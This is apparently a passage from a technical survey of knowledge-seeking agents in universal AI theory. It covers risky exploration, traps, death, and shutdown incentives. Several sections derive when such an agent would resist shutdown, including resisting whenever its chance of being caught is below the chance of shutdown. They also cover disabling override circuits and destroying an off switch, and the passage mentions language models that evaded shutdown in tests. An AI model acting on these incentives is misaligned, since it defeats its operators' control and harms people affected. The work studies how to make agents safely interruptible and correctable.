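| 0.99 | 0.10 | 6 | 6.04 |

The agent collects the safe bits first, because taking the risk earlier could stop it from getting them. After that, the risky action is worth an expected 4 · (1 − p) bits and every other action is worth nothing, so the agent takes the risk for any p below 1. At p = 0.99, it accepts a 99 percent chance of never learning anything again for an expected 0.04 bits. It would make the same choice even if the accident that ends its learning would also kill everyone nearby.

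An observer would see the agent pass up the risky action every time while it collected its six safe bits, and might conclude that it was cautious. Its behavior would then change abruptly, although its objective had stayed the same. Testing such an agent while it still has plenty to learn is therefore of little use for predicting what it will do later.

### Discounting, horizons and ties

Discounting can make the agent take the risk earlier. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the four bits lose much of their value when the agent waits six steps for them, so it takes the risky action first whenever p is below about 0.23. If each step counts for 99 percent, it does so only when p is below about 0.03. Discounting doesn't stop the agent from taking the risk at the end, because a positive value is still above zero after discounting.

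In a noisy world, the safe information may never quite run out. Suppose the safe gains are 1 bit, then ½, then ¼ and so on, and p is 0.99. Without discounting, it is always slightly better to collect one more safe gain before taking the risk, so with an endless horizon there is no best plan. If each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, delaying the risky action by a step loses 1 percent of its 0.04 bits, or 0.0004 bits. The agent then takes the risk after twelve safe steps, because the thirteenth would bring only 0.00024 bits.

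Whether an agent takes the risk also depends on its horizon. An agent with a fixed last step takes the risk at that step. An agent that always looks 20 steps ahead plans to take the risk at the end of its horizon, but that end keeps moving away, so the agent never carries out the plan as long as some safe information remains. This protection is accidental. If the agent learned that the opportunity would disappear after today, it would take the risk today if it had less than about 0.04 bits of safe information within its horizon.

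An agent with a fixed last step and no discounting gains the same from learning something early or late, as long as it learns it in time. With one safe test left and 100 steps to go, it may run the test immediately or sit idle for 99 steps first, so an idle agent hasn't necessarily finished. But its operators can ask it to wait without giving it a reason to object, as long as waiting doesn't put the test at risk. It would also lose less by being switched off when it has less left to learn.

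If all the remaining hypotheses agree about everything the agent could still observe, every action has zero value, and the agent's choice depends on how its designer programmed it to break ties. An agent that takes the first action on a list will stop if that action is to do nothing, while one that picks at random may do something harmful without learning anything from it.

Exact ties of this sort can occur when the agent has a short list of deterministic hypotheses. They are much less likely when it considers every computable world, because there will always be hypotheses that predict a change later. Even waiting provides a little information, since each day without a change rules out the hypotheses that predicted one by then.

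A real agent would also have to estimate these tiny values, and its errors could easily be larger than the differences between them. Leike and Hutter's computability result covers policies that come within a chosen margin of the best value. With a margin of 0.01 bits, an agent still has to take the risky action at p = 0.99 to meet this standard. At p = 0.999 the action is worth 0.004 bits, so the agent meets the standard whether it takes the risk or stays idle.

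A designer could borrow the idea of a threshold from BayesExp and have the agent do nothing when its best option is worth less than, say, 0.05 bits. The agent would then reject the risky action at p = 0.99 but take it at p = 0.98, where it is worth 0.08 bits. The threshold would prevent harm done for very small gains, but the agent would still ignore the harm to others from any experiment worth more than 0.05 bits.

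## Survival and shutdown

A knowledge-seeking agent that accepts a 99 percent chance of destruction for 0.04 bits of information doesn't value survival for its own sake. But it takes that risk only when it has almost nothing else to learn. Until then, it would miss out on information if it were destroyed or an operator switched it off.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau first analyzed the delusion box for agents that cannot die. They then considered an agent whose program is part of the environment, just as a robot's program sits in a computer that someone could damage or reprogram. At each step, the environment returns an observation and the program that will run next. The agent can propose that program, but the environment may substitute another. The agent in effect dies when the new program no longer pursues the old goal.

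For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Learning about dangers helps it survive, but according to Statement 5 it will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose one action is harmless, while another deletes the agent's program for one step before the environment restores it. The agent scores 0 for that step, so, by the same reasoning as for AIXI, it eventually stops trying the second action and would never find out if that action later became harmless.

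In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that, under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. While its program is intact, the agent can have the box show a reward of 1 at every step. They assume that the only other program it could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent's reward is then 1 while its program is intact and 0 otherwise, the same as the survival agent's score. The agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still watch for danger.

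The equivalence is exact only in this special case, and only for agents that already know the true environment, but the reason behind it is more general. An agent that can give itself the highest possible score only has to protect its ability to keep doing so. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to look at the world to spot dangers, which leads to prediction errors.

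A knowledge-seeker can't score endlessly by using the box. Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 7 that it does not reduce to a survival agent. They argue this for a simpler relative, an agent that scores 1 whenever it receives an observation it didn't predict. They assume that this agent would receive only a predictable 0 after losing its program, so it has to survive to score. But survival isn't enough, because an intact agent that sees only what it expected scores nothing.

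Suppose a survival agent, a reward-seeker with a delusion box and a knowledge-seeker each look 100 steps ahead. Each can stay in a shelter, where its program is safe but there is nothing to learn, or go on an expedition. The expedition offers 10 bits of information but carries a 10 percent risk of losing the program at the outset. The survival agent and the reward-seeker each expect 100 points in the shelter and 90 on the expedition, so they stay. The knowledge-seeker expects 0 bits in the shelter and 9 on the expedition, so it goes. If it could first reduce the risk to 1 percent, it would expect 9.9 bits, so it would give up to about 0.9 bits for the protection. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous".

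### Death as the end of observations

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a simpler definition, in which an agent dies when its environment stops returning observations. They interpret any amount by which the probabilities in a universal mixture fall short of 1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. They prove that, for a reward-seeking agent, dying is then equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

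Whether such an agent avoids death depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, but seeks death if every reward is negative.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how much the sign of the rewards matters. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time it is chosen there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, and each later one by half the weight of the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent chooses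 the risky action, because ending the interaction avoids further negative rewards. If the interaction could not end, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so, instead of continuing to make itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

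An information-seeking agent has no such range of rewards to shift. Its expected information gain is never negative, and the chance of receiving no observation adds nothing to it. Death is therefore worth zero and every alternative is worth zero or more, so the agent never strictly prefers death, although it may be indifferent once it has nothing left to learn. If a designer subtracted 0.01 bits for every step the agent runs, it would seek death once it expected to learn less than that per step, but knowledge would no longer be its only objective.

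The 2011 agent that scores a history by −ρ(h), the negative of the remaining prior weight, lacks this protection. Its scores are always below zero, so if death counts as zero, death is the best outcome. In the earlier example with four hypotheses, the best two-step plan scores −0.344, while an action that ended all observations would score 0. The problem doesn't arise in Ring and Orseau's setting, where observations continue after the agent has lost its program. Scoring histories by 1 − ρ(h) fixes the problem without changing how the agent ranks safe experiments.

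An agent also can't learn about its own death by experiencing it. Suppose it starts out considering two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one with a 10 percent chance of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, it will give the dangerous world a probability of only 11 percent, even if that is the world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, on the path it actually follows, goes to zero whatever the true chance is.

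That result is about beliefs and holds whatever actions an agent takes, so it also applies to a knowledge-seeker with the same prior. Each dangerous experiment the agent survives makes it more confident that the next one is safe.

AIXI and an information-seeking agent treat untested dangers differently. If AIXI believes that jumping off a cliff might kill it, and it has a good alternative, it never jumps and never finds out whether the jump is fatal. An information-seeking agent that thinks the jump is equally likely to be harmless or fatal expects to gain half a bit from jumping, because surviving would teach it 1 bit. If time allows, it will first learn everything it can safely, and then jump.

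Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability should be interpreted as death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of dying, and they note that a hypothesis may just stop making predictions. An agent that doesn't know what comes next could assume the worst possible continuation. In their example, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, so the risky policy becomes worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. The choice of interpretation should matter less to a knowledge-seeker, because its worst continuation is one where it learns nothing, and that has the same value as death, zero.

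### What a shutdown costs

The incentive to avoid a shutdown follows directly from the definition of expected information gain. Suppose an agent expects to learn R bits if it keeps running, and there is a probability q that its operators will switch it off before it learns any of them. If it does nothing, it expects (1 − q) · R bits. If it can prevent the shutdown at a cost of c bits, for example by spending time on this instead of on experiments, it expects R − c. It therefore prevents the shutdown whenever

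c < q · R

If q = 0.05, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 bits to stay on when R = 10, but only 0.005 bits when R = 0.1.

As the agent learns, it has less to gain from staying on, but it also has less to gain from anything else it could do, so it doesn't become easier to switch off. Suppose preventing the shutdown takes time in which the agent would have learned 2 percent of the remaining information, R. It loses 0.2 bits if R is 10 bits and 0.002 bits if R is 0.1 bits. Both losses are smaller than the most it would give up to stay on, so it prevents the shutdown in both cases.

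When the only drawback of resisting shutdown is the risk of getting caught, the amount left to learn, R, doesn't affect whether the agent resists. Suppose resistance works unless the operators notice, in which case they always switch the agent off. If they notice with probability s, resisting is worth (1 − s) · R. Doing nothing is worth (1 − q) · R, where q is the chance that the agent is shut down anyway. The agent therefore resists whenever s is less than q. If q is 5 percent, it resists when its chance of getting caught is below 5 percent, whether it has 10 bits left to learn or a millionth of a bit.

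The incentive does weaken relative to any loss that stays fixed in bits. If the designers subtract 0.01 bits from the agent's score for tampering with its switch, the penalty deters it when R is 0.1 but not when R is 10. A penalty larger than the entropy of the agent's current beliefs would always deter the agent, because R can't exceed that entropy. However, the penalty would give the agent a second objective.

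How much the agent loses also depends on the kind of shutdown. It loses nothing from a pause that leaves enough time for every experiment, or from a shutdown after which a backup resumes with the same history. But a knowledge-seeker counts only what its own history reveals, so it loses all R bits if another machine replaces it, even if the new machine completes the research and people learn just as much. An agent whose goal was to cure a disease, by contrast, might accept a more capable successor.

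### The general argument for staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to stay on. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a chess-playing robot that will try to prevent people from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as self-preservation, because they make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.

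In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because agents can have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine that found it useful to stay on might care more about what people wanted.

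This is a good objection to the claim that nearly all advanced machines would resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to a pure knowledge-seeker, which by definition has no other goal that could outweigh the information it would lose if it were shut down. The objection does suggest giving the agent other goals as a remedy.

Critics also dispute the mathematical versions of the argument. In a 2021 theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world. A shutdown state leads only back to itself, so for most of these assignments some other state is better. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. The same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and count sheep there forever, which suggests that counting reward assignments is a poor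 way to predict what a real agent will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds certain biases, such as one toward choices that leave less to chance.

A knowledge-seeker's objective is known, so its incentive doesn't depend on any such counting. Shutdown is worth zero to it, and staying on is worth R. Dreamland, however many states it has, is also worth zero once the agent can predict everything there, because the agent is then trapped with nothing left to learn.

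*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent reliably prevents anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what would happen while it runs, and presses the button itself if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. An ideal information-seeking agent fits these assumptions because it ranks plans only by expected information. The theorem therefore implies that it will prevent anyone from pressing the button as long as it has more to learn by running.

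Thorstad replies that people usually have a reason for asking an agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, so an agent that cares about harm may comply. He compares this to his dog, which drops food it has found on the street when told to, even though it would rather eat it. Designers can build on this idea by making an agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a request to stop as information about its own goal.

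A knowledge-seeking agent has no uncertainty about its goal. A shutdown request teaches it something about its operators, but changes the value of staying on only if it changes how much the agent expects to learn. If the operators explain that the next experiment would poison a river, the agent learns more about the river but has just as much reason to run any experiment that is still informative.

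In tests, some current language models have evaded shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions often stop this. We can infer little from these results about an agent that seeks only knowledge.

### Agents that can be interrupted

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a way to keep a reward-seeking agent from learning to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Suppose carrying earns a reward of 1 and sorting for the same length of time earns 0.6. It rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so going out earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes. A robot might learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

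Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior instead of an event in its environment. When the operator sends a signal, a separate rule takes over the agent's actions, for example by making it stand still. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the policy that would be optimal for the task without them. Such an agent learns to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again.

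Some standard learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the agent will make the best choice next, so its estimates aren't distorted if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually comes next, so forced actions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use the action its own policy would have chosen.

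They also prove that a version of Lattimore and Hutter's randomly exploring agent is safely interruptible, by the weak standard of optimality, in all deterministic computable environments. The agent must be able to ignore some interruptions, or they could prevent it from ever exploring certain situations. At step t, it obeys a signal with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, it has a 7 percent chance of ignoring a signal after a million steps, though an operator can repeat the signal at the next step.

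These proofs concern reward, but the definition of the information-seeking agent suggests that the method could partly carry over. The agent's hypotheses don't predict its own actions, and it plans as if it will choose all of them. Suppose operators interrupt it by overriding its actions while its observations continue. The agent applies Bayes' rule to forced actions as it does to any others, and its plans ignore future overrides. In effect it sets q to zero, so it gives up nothing to prevent them. If operators instead cut off its observations, its hypotheses can predict this, and it again has an incentive worth q · R bits to prevent the interruption.

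Orseau and Armstrong haven't proved this for knowledge-seekers, and it depends on a strict separation between the agent and its environment. A real machine could discover the circuit that overrides it, as it discovers anything else. If it learned to predict when the circuit would stop its experiments, and used those predictions in its plans, it would again have a reason to disable the circuit.

Even an agent that is indifferent to interruptions may destroy its off switch, because it has no reason to protect it. If taking the switch apart would give the agent 0.01 bits of information and its other options would give it less, it will do so. For this reason, Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction, also requires a tendency to repair broken safety devices.

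Ignoring interruptions can be dangerous in other ways. If an agent's operators are due to stop it in an hour but it plans as if it will run all night, it may start a chemical reaction that needs constant attention. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, because the agent should prepare for them without resisting them.

### Recent proposals

In 2026 work that Thorstad reviews, Carissa Cullen, Elliott Thornley and colleagues instead trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to make the best use of its time whether it gets two steps or five, but it doesn't prefer five to two. In small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay their shutdown, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for using their time well and for choosing evenly between the available run lengths.

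A knowledge-seeker with preferences of this kind would have no reason to give up bits for a longer run, though it might still delay its shutdown about half the time when this lost it no bits. Thorstad's main objection is that the loss of performance has no upper limit, because the agent chooses short and long runs equally often however many coins a longer run would bring. A knowledge-seeker would likewise be indifferent between a short run that yields 1 bit and a long one that yields 1,000, if it made the best use of each. It would therefore have no particular reason to keep running long enough to complete a slow experiment.

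*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to stop AI systems, reports that Vincent Conitzer proposed in March 2026 to build agents whose primary goal is to be switched off. Like Martin and colleagues' tripwire, this makes shutdown attractive instead of merely acceptable. But seeking knowledge would be secondary for such an agent.

*The Law of Stop* recommends relying less on the agent's design and more on outside controls, such as limits on what a system can do without permission. For a knowledge-seeker, the most useful controls would make resistance impossible or almost certain to fail. Making resistance merely risky works poorly when a shutdown is already likely, because the agent has little to lose. An agent that expects a 90 percent chance of being switched off will resist unless its operators would catch at least 90 percent of attempts.

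## Traps and the cost of trying everything, 2013 to 2021

A knowledge-seeking agent can end its own learning by entering a trap. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues claimed that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, later proved a result about reward-seeking agents that seems to conflict with this claim. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, they showed that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable world will, under one further assumption, eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

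### Which traps the agent avoids

The 2013 claim fits the definition of the agent. In a trap that ends learning, all the remaining hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so the expected information gain of every later step is zero. An action that leads into the trap is worth only what the agent learns on the way in. Orseau gave Muehlhauser the example of an anvil about to fall on a robot. If the robot's sensors and motors count as part of its environment, its hypotheses can predict that the anvil will destroy them and that the robot will then receive no more information. The robot therefore has a reason to step aside if it has anything left to learn.

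The agent will risk a trap if the same action might also lead to enough information. Suppose a door is about to lock for good, and the agent can either go through it or stay where it is. It thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the door leads to a trap, a sealed and empty room, and a 5 percent chance that it leads to a library with 100 bits to learn. Finding out which room is there provides 0.286 bits on average, and the library adds an average of 5 bits. If the agent could learn only 3 bits by staying, it goes through the door, because it expects to learn 5.286 bits that way.

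The agent also avoids only the traps that its hypotheses predict. If it gives acid a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its sensors, it will handle acid freely, whatever acid really does. Even a careful agent can't avoid every trap. Suppose one of two doors leads to the library and the other to the empty room, and nothing outside shows which is which. Any rule for choosing a door fails in one of the two possible worlds. The agent expects 51 bits from either door and none from waiting, so it picks one and has an even chance of entering the trap.

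A value-destroying trap is the permanent loss of something that others care about. It influences a knowledge-seeking agent only through the information lost with it. If the agent has 10 bits left to learn and can learn 2 of them only from the last living frogs of a species, the frogs' extinction matters to it only because it would lose those 2 bits.

| What happens | What the agent loses | What other people lose |
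|---|---|---|
| An anvil destroys the agent's sensors | 10 bits | A machine they can replace |
| The last frogs die | 2 bits | A species |
| An explosion destroys the sensors and kills the last frogs | 10 bits | The machine and a species |
| The last frogs die after the agent has finished studying them | 0 bits | A species |

To the agent, the explosion is no worse than the anvil, because the 10 bits already include the 2 it could learn from the frogs. It would let the frogs die to save its sensors, and once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to keep them alive. The claim that the agent avoids inescapable traps covers the anvil and the explosion, but not the extinction of a species it has finished studying, even though extinction is also inescapable.

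### The "try everything" lemma

Much research on reward-seeking agents assumes that the agent can get from any state of its world to any other. Such a world, called ergodic, has no traps, so the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter dropped this assumption and asked what happens to asymptotically optimal agents in a dangerous world.

Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard because an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Researchers already knew that agents can fall into traps if they aim for a stricter standard, which compares them with the best that was possible from the start. The new result shows that aiming for asymptotic optimality is dangerous too.

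As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An agent that meets the strong standard can't leave a question like this unanswered.

The "try everything" lemma makes this precise for any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognize, such as standing at the edge of a cliff. Given any fixed plan that a program could carry out and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for that many steps from that situation infinitely often. The lemma assumes that the true world doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the No Heaven assumption.

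The proof works by contradiction. It is easiest to follow for a plan with a single step, jumping off the cliff:

1. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the edge but jumps only three times in total, surviving each time.
2. Imagine another world that is the same as the true one until the fourth jump and pays the maximal reward forever after it. A program for this world needs only the program for the true world, a rule for recognizing the edge and the jump, and the number four. The imagined world is therefore computable.
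3. The agent never jumps a fourth time, so it has the same history in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of its policy doesn't approach the maximum of 1. Suppose it stays at 0.6.
4. In the imagined world, the agent could get a value of 1 by jumping whenever it stands at the edge. It therefore falls short by 0.4 each time, and these occasions never stop. But a strongly optimal agent's shortfall must go to zero in every computable world, including this one.
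5. The agent must therefore jump a fourth time. The same argument then requires a fifth jump, a sixth and so on.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent takes the first step of a two-step plan infinitely often but completes the plan only three times, it keeps reaching a point where one more step could bring maximal reward forever, so the same argument applies to that second step.

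Orseau used the same kind of imagined world to show that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent that has to do well in all such worlds can never stop probing, even when a probe might kill it.

The proof requires the No Heaven assumption because an agent already receiving almost the maximal reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the cliff. If people decided to reward an agent this well forever, and the agent could recognize this, it could safely stop exploring. The assumption allows the maximal reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it doesn't fill nearly all of the future that matters to the agent. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, the existing agents BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling try everything even in worlds where the assumption fails.

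### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world without a heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting a recognizable opportunity to follow some computable plan for a fixed number of steps, and the plan has at least some small, fixed probability ε of causing the event. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

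The proof needs one more step after the lemma. If the event stays accessible, the agent follows the relevant plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt has a probability of at least ε of causing the event, so the chance that it hasn't happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 percent after 10,000.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter apply the theorem to the event that something destroys the agent. They need only a set of histories that fits the idea of destruction, not an exact definition. For skeptical readers, they suggest the set of histories for which, if asked whether the agent seemed to have been destroyed, you would say yes with probability above 0.9.

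If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. The word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot with no way to bring about its own destruction would have lost most of its power to act. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means. Catt's thesis puts the result more bluntly, saying of an asymptotically optimal agent that "essentially it will die". That wording leaves out the No Heaven assumption and the possibility that the agent survives because it has become powerless.

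Agents that meet only the weak standard, such as BayesExp, can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. For these agents, the theorem covers only events they could cause from a situation that keeps taking up a fixed share of their time. An agent that reaches a cliff edge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on may never jump.

The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to value-destroying traps. Either the frogs go extinct or the agent eventually loses every recognizable opportunity to cause their extinction. The same is true of a war or the death of a particular person. An operator could protect the frogs by putting them permanently out of the agent's reach, but would have to do the same for everything else worth protecting.

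The theorem sets no time limit, which makes it less alarming in practice. Inq almost never completes a long expedition, so it might have to run for far longer than any machine lasts before it carried out a fatal plan with many steps. This delay offers much less protection against a short fatal plan, such as one step off a cliff.

A second objection to the conclusion is that the standard is too demanding. It requires the agent to do well in every computable world, including one where gravity fails at the thousandth jump, and few designers would ask for that. If a designer excludes such worlds, the proof no longer works, because it relies on the agent having to do well in them. But a designer who excludes too many worlds may exclude the real one, and many real dangers are less far-fetched than a change in gravity. Assuming that nature is regular doesn't tell someone whether to try an untested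 drug. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider general worlds because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which no short list of states fully describes.

### How AIXI escapes

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with a simplified agent that reasons like AIXI but considers far fewer worlds. One of its two actions is safe and always pays ½. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to this step never coming and probability 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its being step i, so the probability that the action pays from the start, step 0, is ¼. Each step counts 90 percent as much as the one before, and values are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

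Always choosing the safe action has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries the other action once at the beginning, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe action for good. This plan has a value of

¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

The plan is better than never exploring, so the agent explores early on.

Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the action had started paying by then. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103, or about 99 percent. Even if the agent assumes that the action would pay immediately in all the other worlds, another try is worth at most

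102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action from then on.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable given their theorem. However, nothing in their example is dangerous, and the agent stops only because it loses reward with each try. This reasoning also does not prevent AIXI from taking a fatal action that it wrongly expects to bring high reward. How much AIXI explores depends on its prior, and a designer would need some other reason to believe that a particular prior makes it stop in time.

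### Does the result apply to a knowledge-seeker?

The theorem is about agents that are asymptotically optimal at collecting reward, whereas Leike and Hutter claim strong optimality for the information-seeking agent only at its own goal. The proof also doesn't apply directly to that agent, because the heaven it imagines has no exact counterpart for knowledge. A world can give a reward of 1 at every step forever, but it can't give 1 bit at every step forever to an agent whose prior has finite entropy.

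A knowledge-seeker tends to try every harmless action anyway, but for a different reason. If it considers every computable world, then for every n it has a hypothesis that the nth attempt at an action will have a new result. It can rule out that hypothesis only by making the attempt, which eventually becomes the most informative option left. BayesExp and Inq explore as a knowledge-seeker does, and they satisfy the lemma for much the same reason.

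Fatal actions are different because a knowledge-seeker that dies loses all the information it could still have gained. If the agent, like the child, is unsure whether it could fly off a cliff, it first gathers the information it can get safely, as in the earlier example. Jumping becomes attractive only when there is little else left to learn.

The agent can use the time to study the danger safely. It can drop stones to refute theories in which nothing falls. But stones would fall the same way in a world where the agent can fly, so these experiments leave the odds between that world and the true one unchanged. If the program for the world where the agent flies is 20 bits longer, the agent gives that world a probability of about 1 in a million. Surviving the jump would then teach the agent about 20 bits, so it expects to gain about 0.00002 bits by jumping. Safe experiments can make a fatal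 one much less informative and so delay it, but they can't reduce its value to exactly zero.

Whether the agent ever jumps then depends on its discounting and horizon, as with the risky action in the earlier example. This is an argument that many versions of a knowledge-seeker would accept the risk sooner or later, not a general proof that a knowledge-seeker destroys itself.

The delay protects the agent much better than it protects anyone else. Suppose the agent has finished studying the last frogs, and an experiment that would kill them would yield 0.01 bits. With 5 bits left to learn elsewhere, the agent puts off the jump, which would prevent it from learning them. It has no such reason to put off the frog experiment, because it could still learn the 5 bits afterward. An agent that tries everything may therefore reach the value-destroying traps while it is still working.

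### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Researchers have suggested many ways to make exploration safer. An agent can practice in a simulation, as driving systems do, or take only actions from which it can probably return to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the problem to raising children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes do no permanent harm: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Meanwhile, the child is supposed to learn enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

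Their own proposal is to have a trusted mentor do the exploring. An earlier version appears in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which describes an agent called BoMAI. BoMAI works in episodes of fixed length, pursuing reward in most of them and handing control to a human mentor for the whole of the others. The probability of a handover is η times the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1.

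This rule makes the agent ask for help less and less. An agent that hands over with probability p expects to gain at least p / η bits if it does so, and so at least p² / η bits per episode on average. These expected gains can't add up to more than the entropy of its prior. If that entropy is 100 bits and η is 1, the agent expects at most 10,000 episodes in which the probability of a handover is 10 percent or more.

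Mentee, the agent presented with the theorem about traps, extends this to an agent that plans beyond the current episode. It has a prior over possible environments and another over the policies that its mentor might be following, and it counts information about both. At each step it hands control to the mentor with probability

β = Σ over m of Σ over k of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] · min { 1, (η / m) · G(m, k) }

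Here m is the length of a possible handover in steps, and k is how many steps ago it could have begun. The value of k runs from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. If η is 0.1 and Mentee has lately expected 1 bit per step from handovers of every length, it asks the mentor 10 percent of the time. At 0.01 bits per step, it asks once in 1,000 steps. The formula resembles Inq's, but Inq calculates how much it would learn from the most informative plan and carries out that plan itself, while Mentee calculates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act.

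When Mentee isn't asking for help, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume that Mentee has a bounded horizon and that its priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They prove that, with probability 1, β goes to zero and Mentee eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. As with Inq, the first result follows from the limit on total information gain. Once Mentee has almost nothing to learn from the mentor, its predictions about the mentor's policy are almost correct, so it would notice if that policy were better than its own.

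The mentor must be trustworthy about the dangers but doesn't need to be good at the task. The mentor could be a pilot for flying an aircraft, or a surgeon for surgery. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it better to have a supervisor block dangerous actions than to rely on a mentor, if the supervisor can recognize every such action in time. But in a complicated world, a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions just because it is long and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. A supervisor with the same knowledge would fail to block it.

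Mentee's guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never find a reward that the mentor doesn't know how to reach. The guarantee doesn't ensure safety either. Mentee still chooses most of its own actions, and if it generalizes badly from what it has seen, it can enter a trap while pursuing reward. In 2022, Catt wrote that no known agent had a stronger guarantee in general computable worlds without also being subject to the theorem about destruction. He left open the question of how far Inq and Mentee are from being computable.

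### Mentee in a maze with traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter added traps to an AIXIjs maze and tested Mentee in it. Every dispenser was at least five moves from the start. An agent that stepped into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Each tile had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap, so an agent that stepped onto ten new tiles without knowing where the traps were would have an 11 percent chance of avoiding them all.

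The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did not start with this information, so it considered every policy that assigns each tile a set of allowed directions and picks among them at random. Each tile has 15 possible sets, which makes 15^100 policies, but the program could track them one tile at a time.

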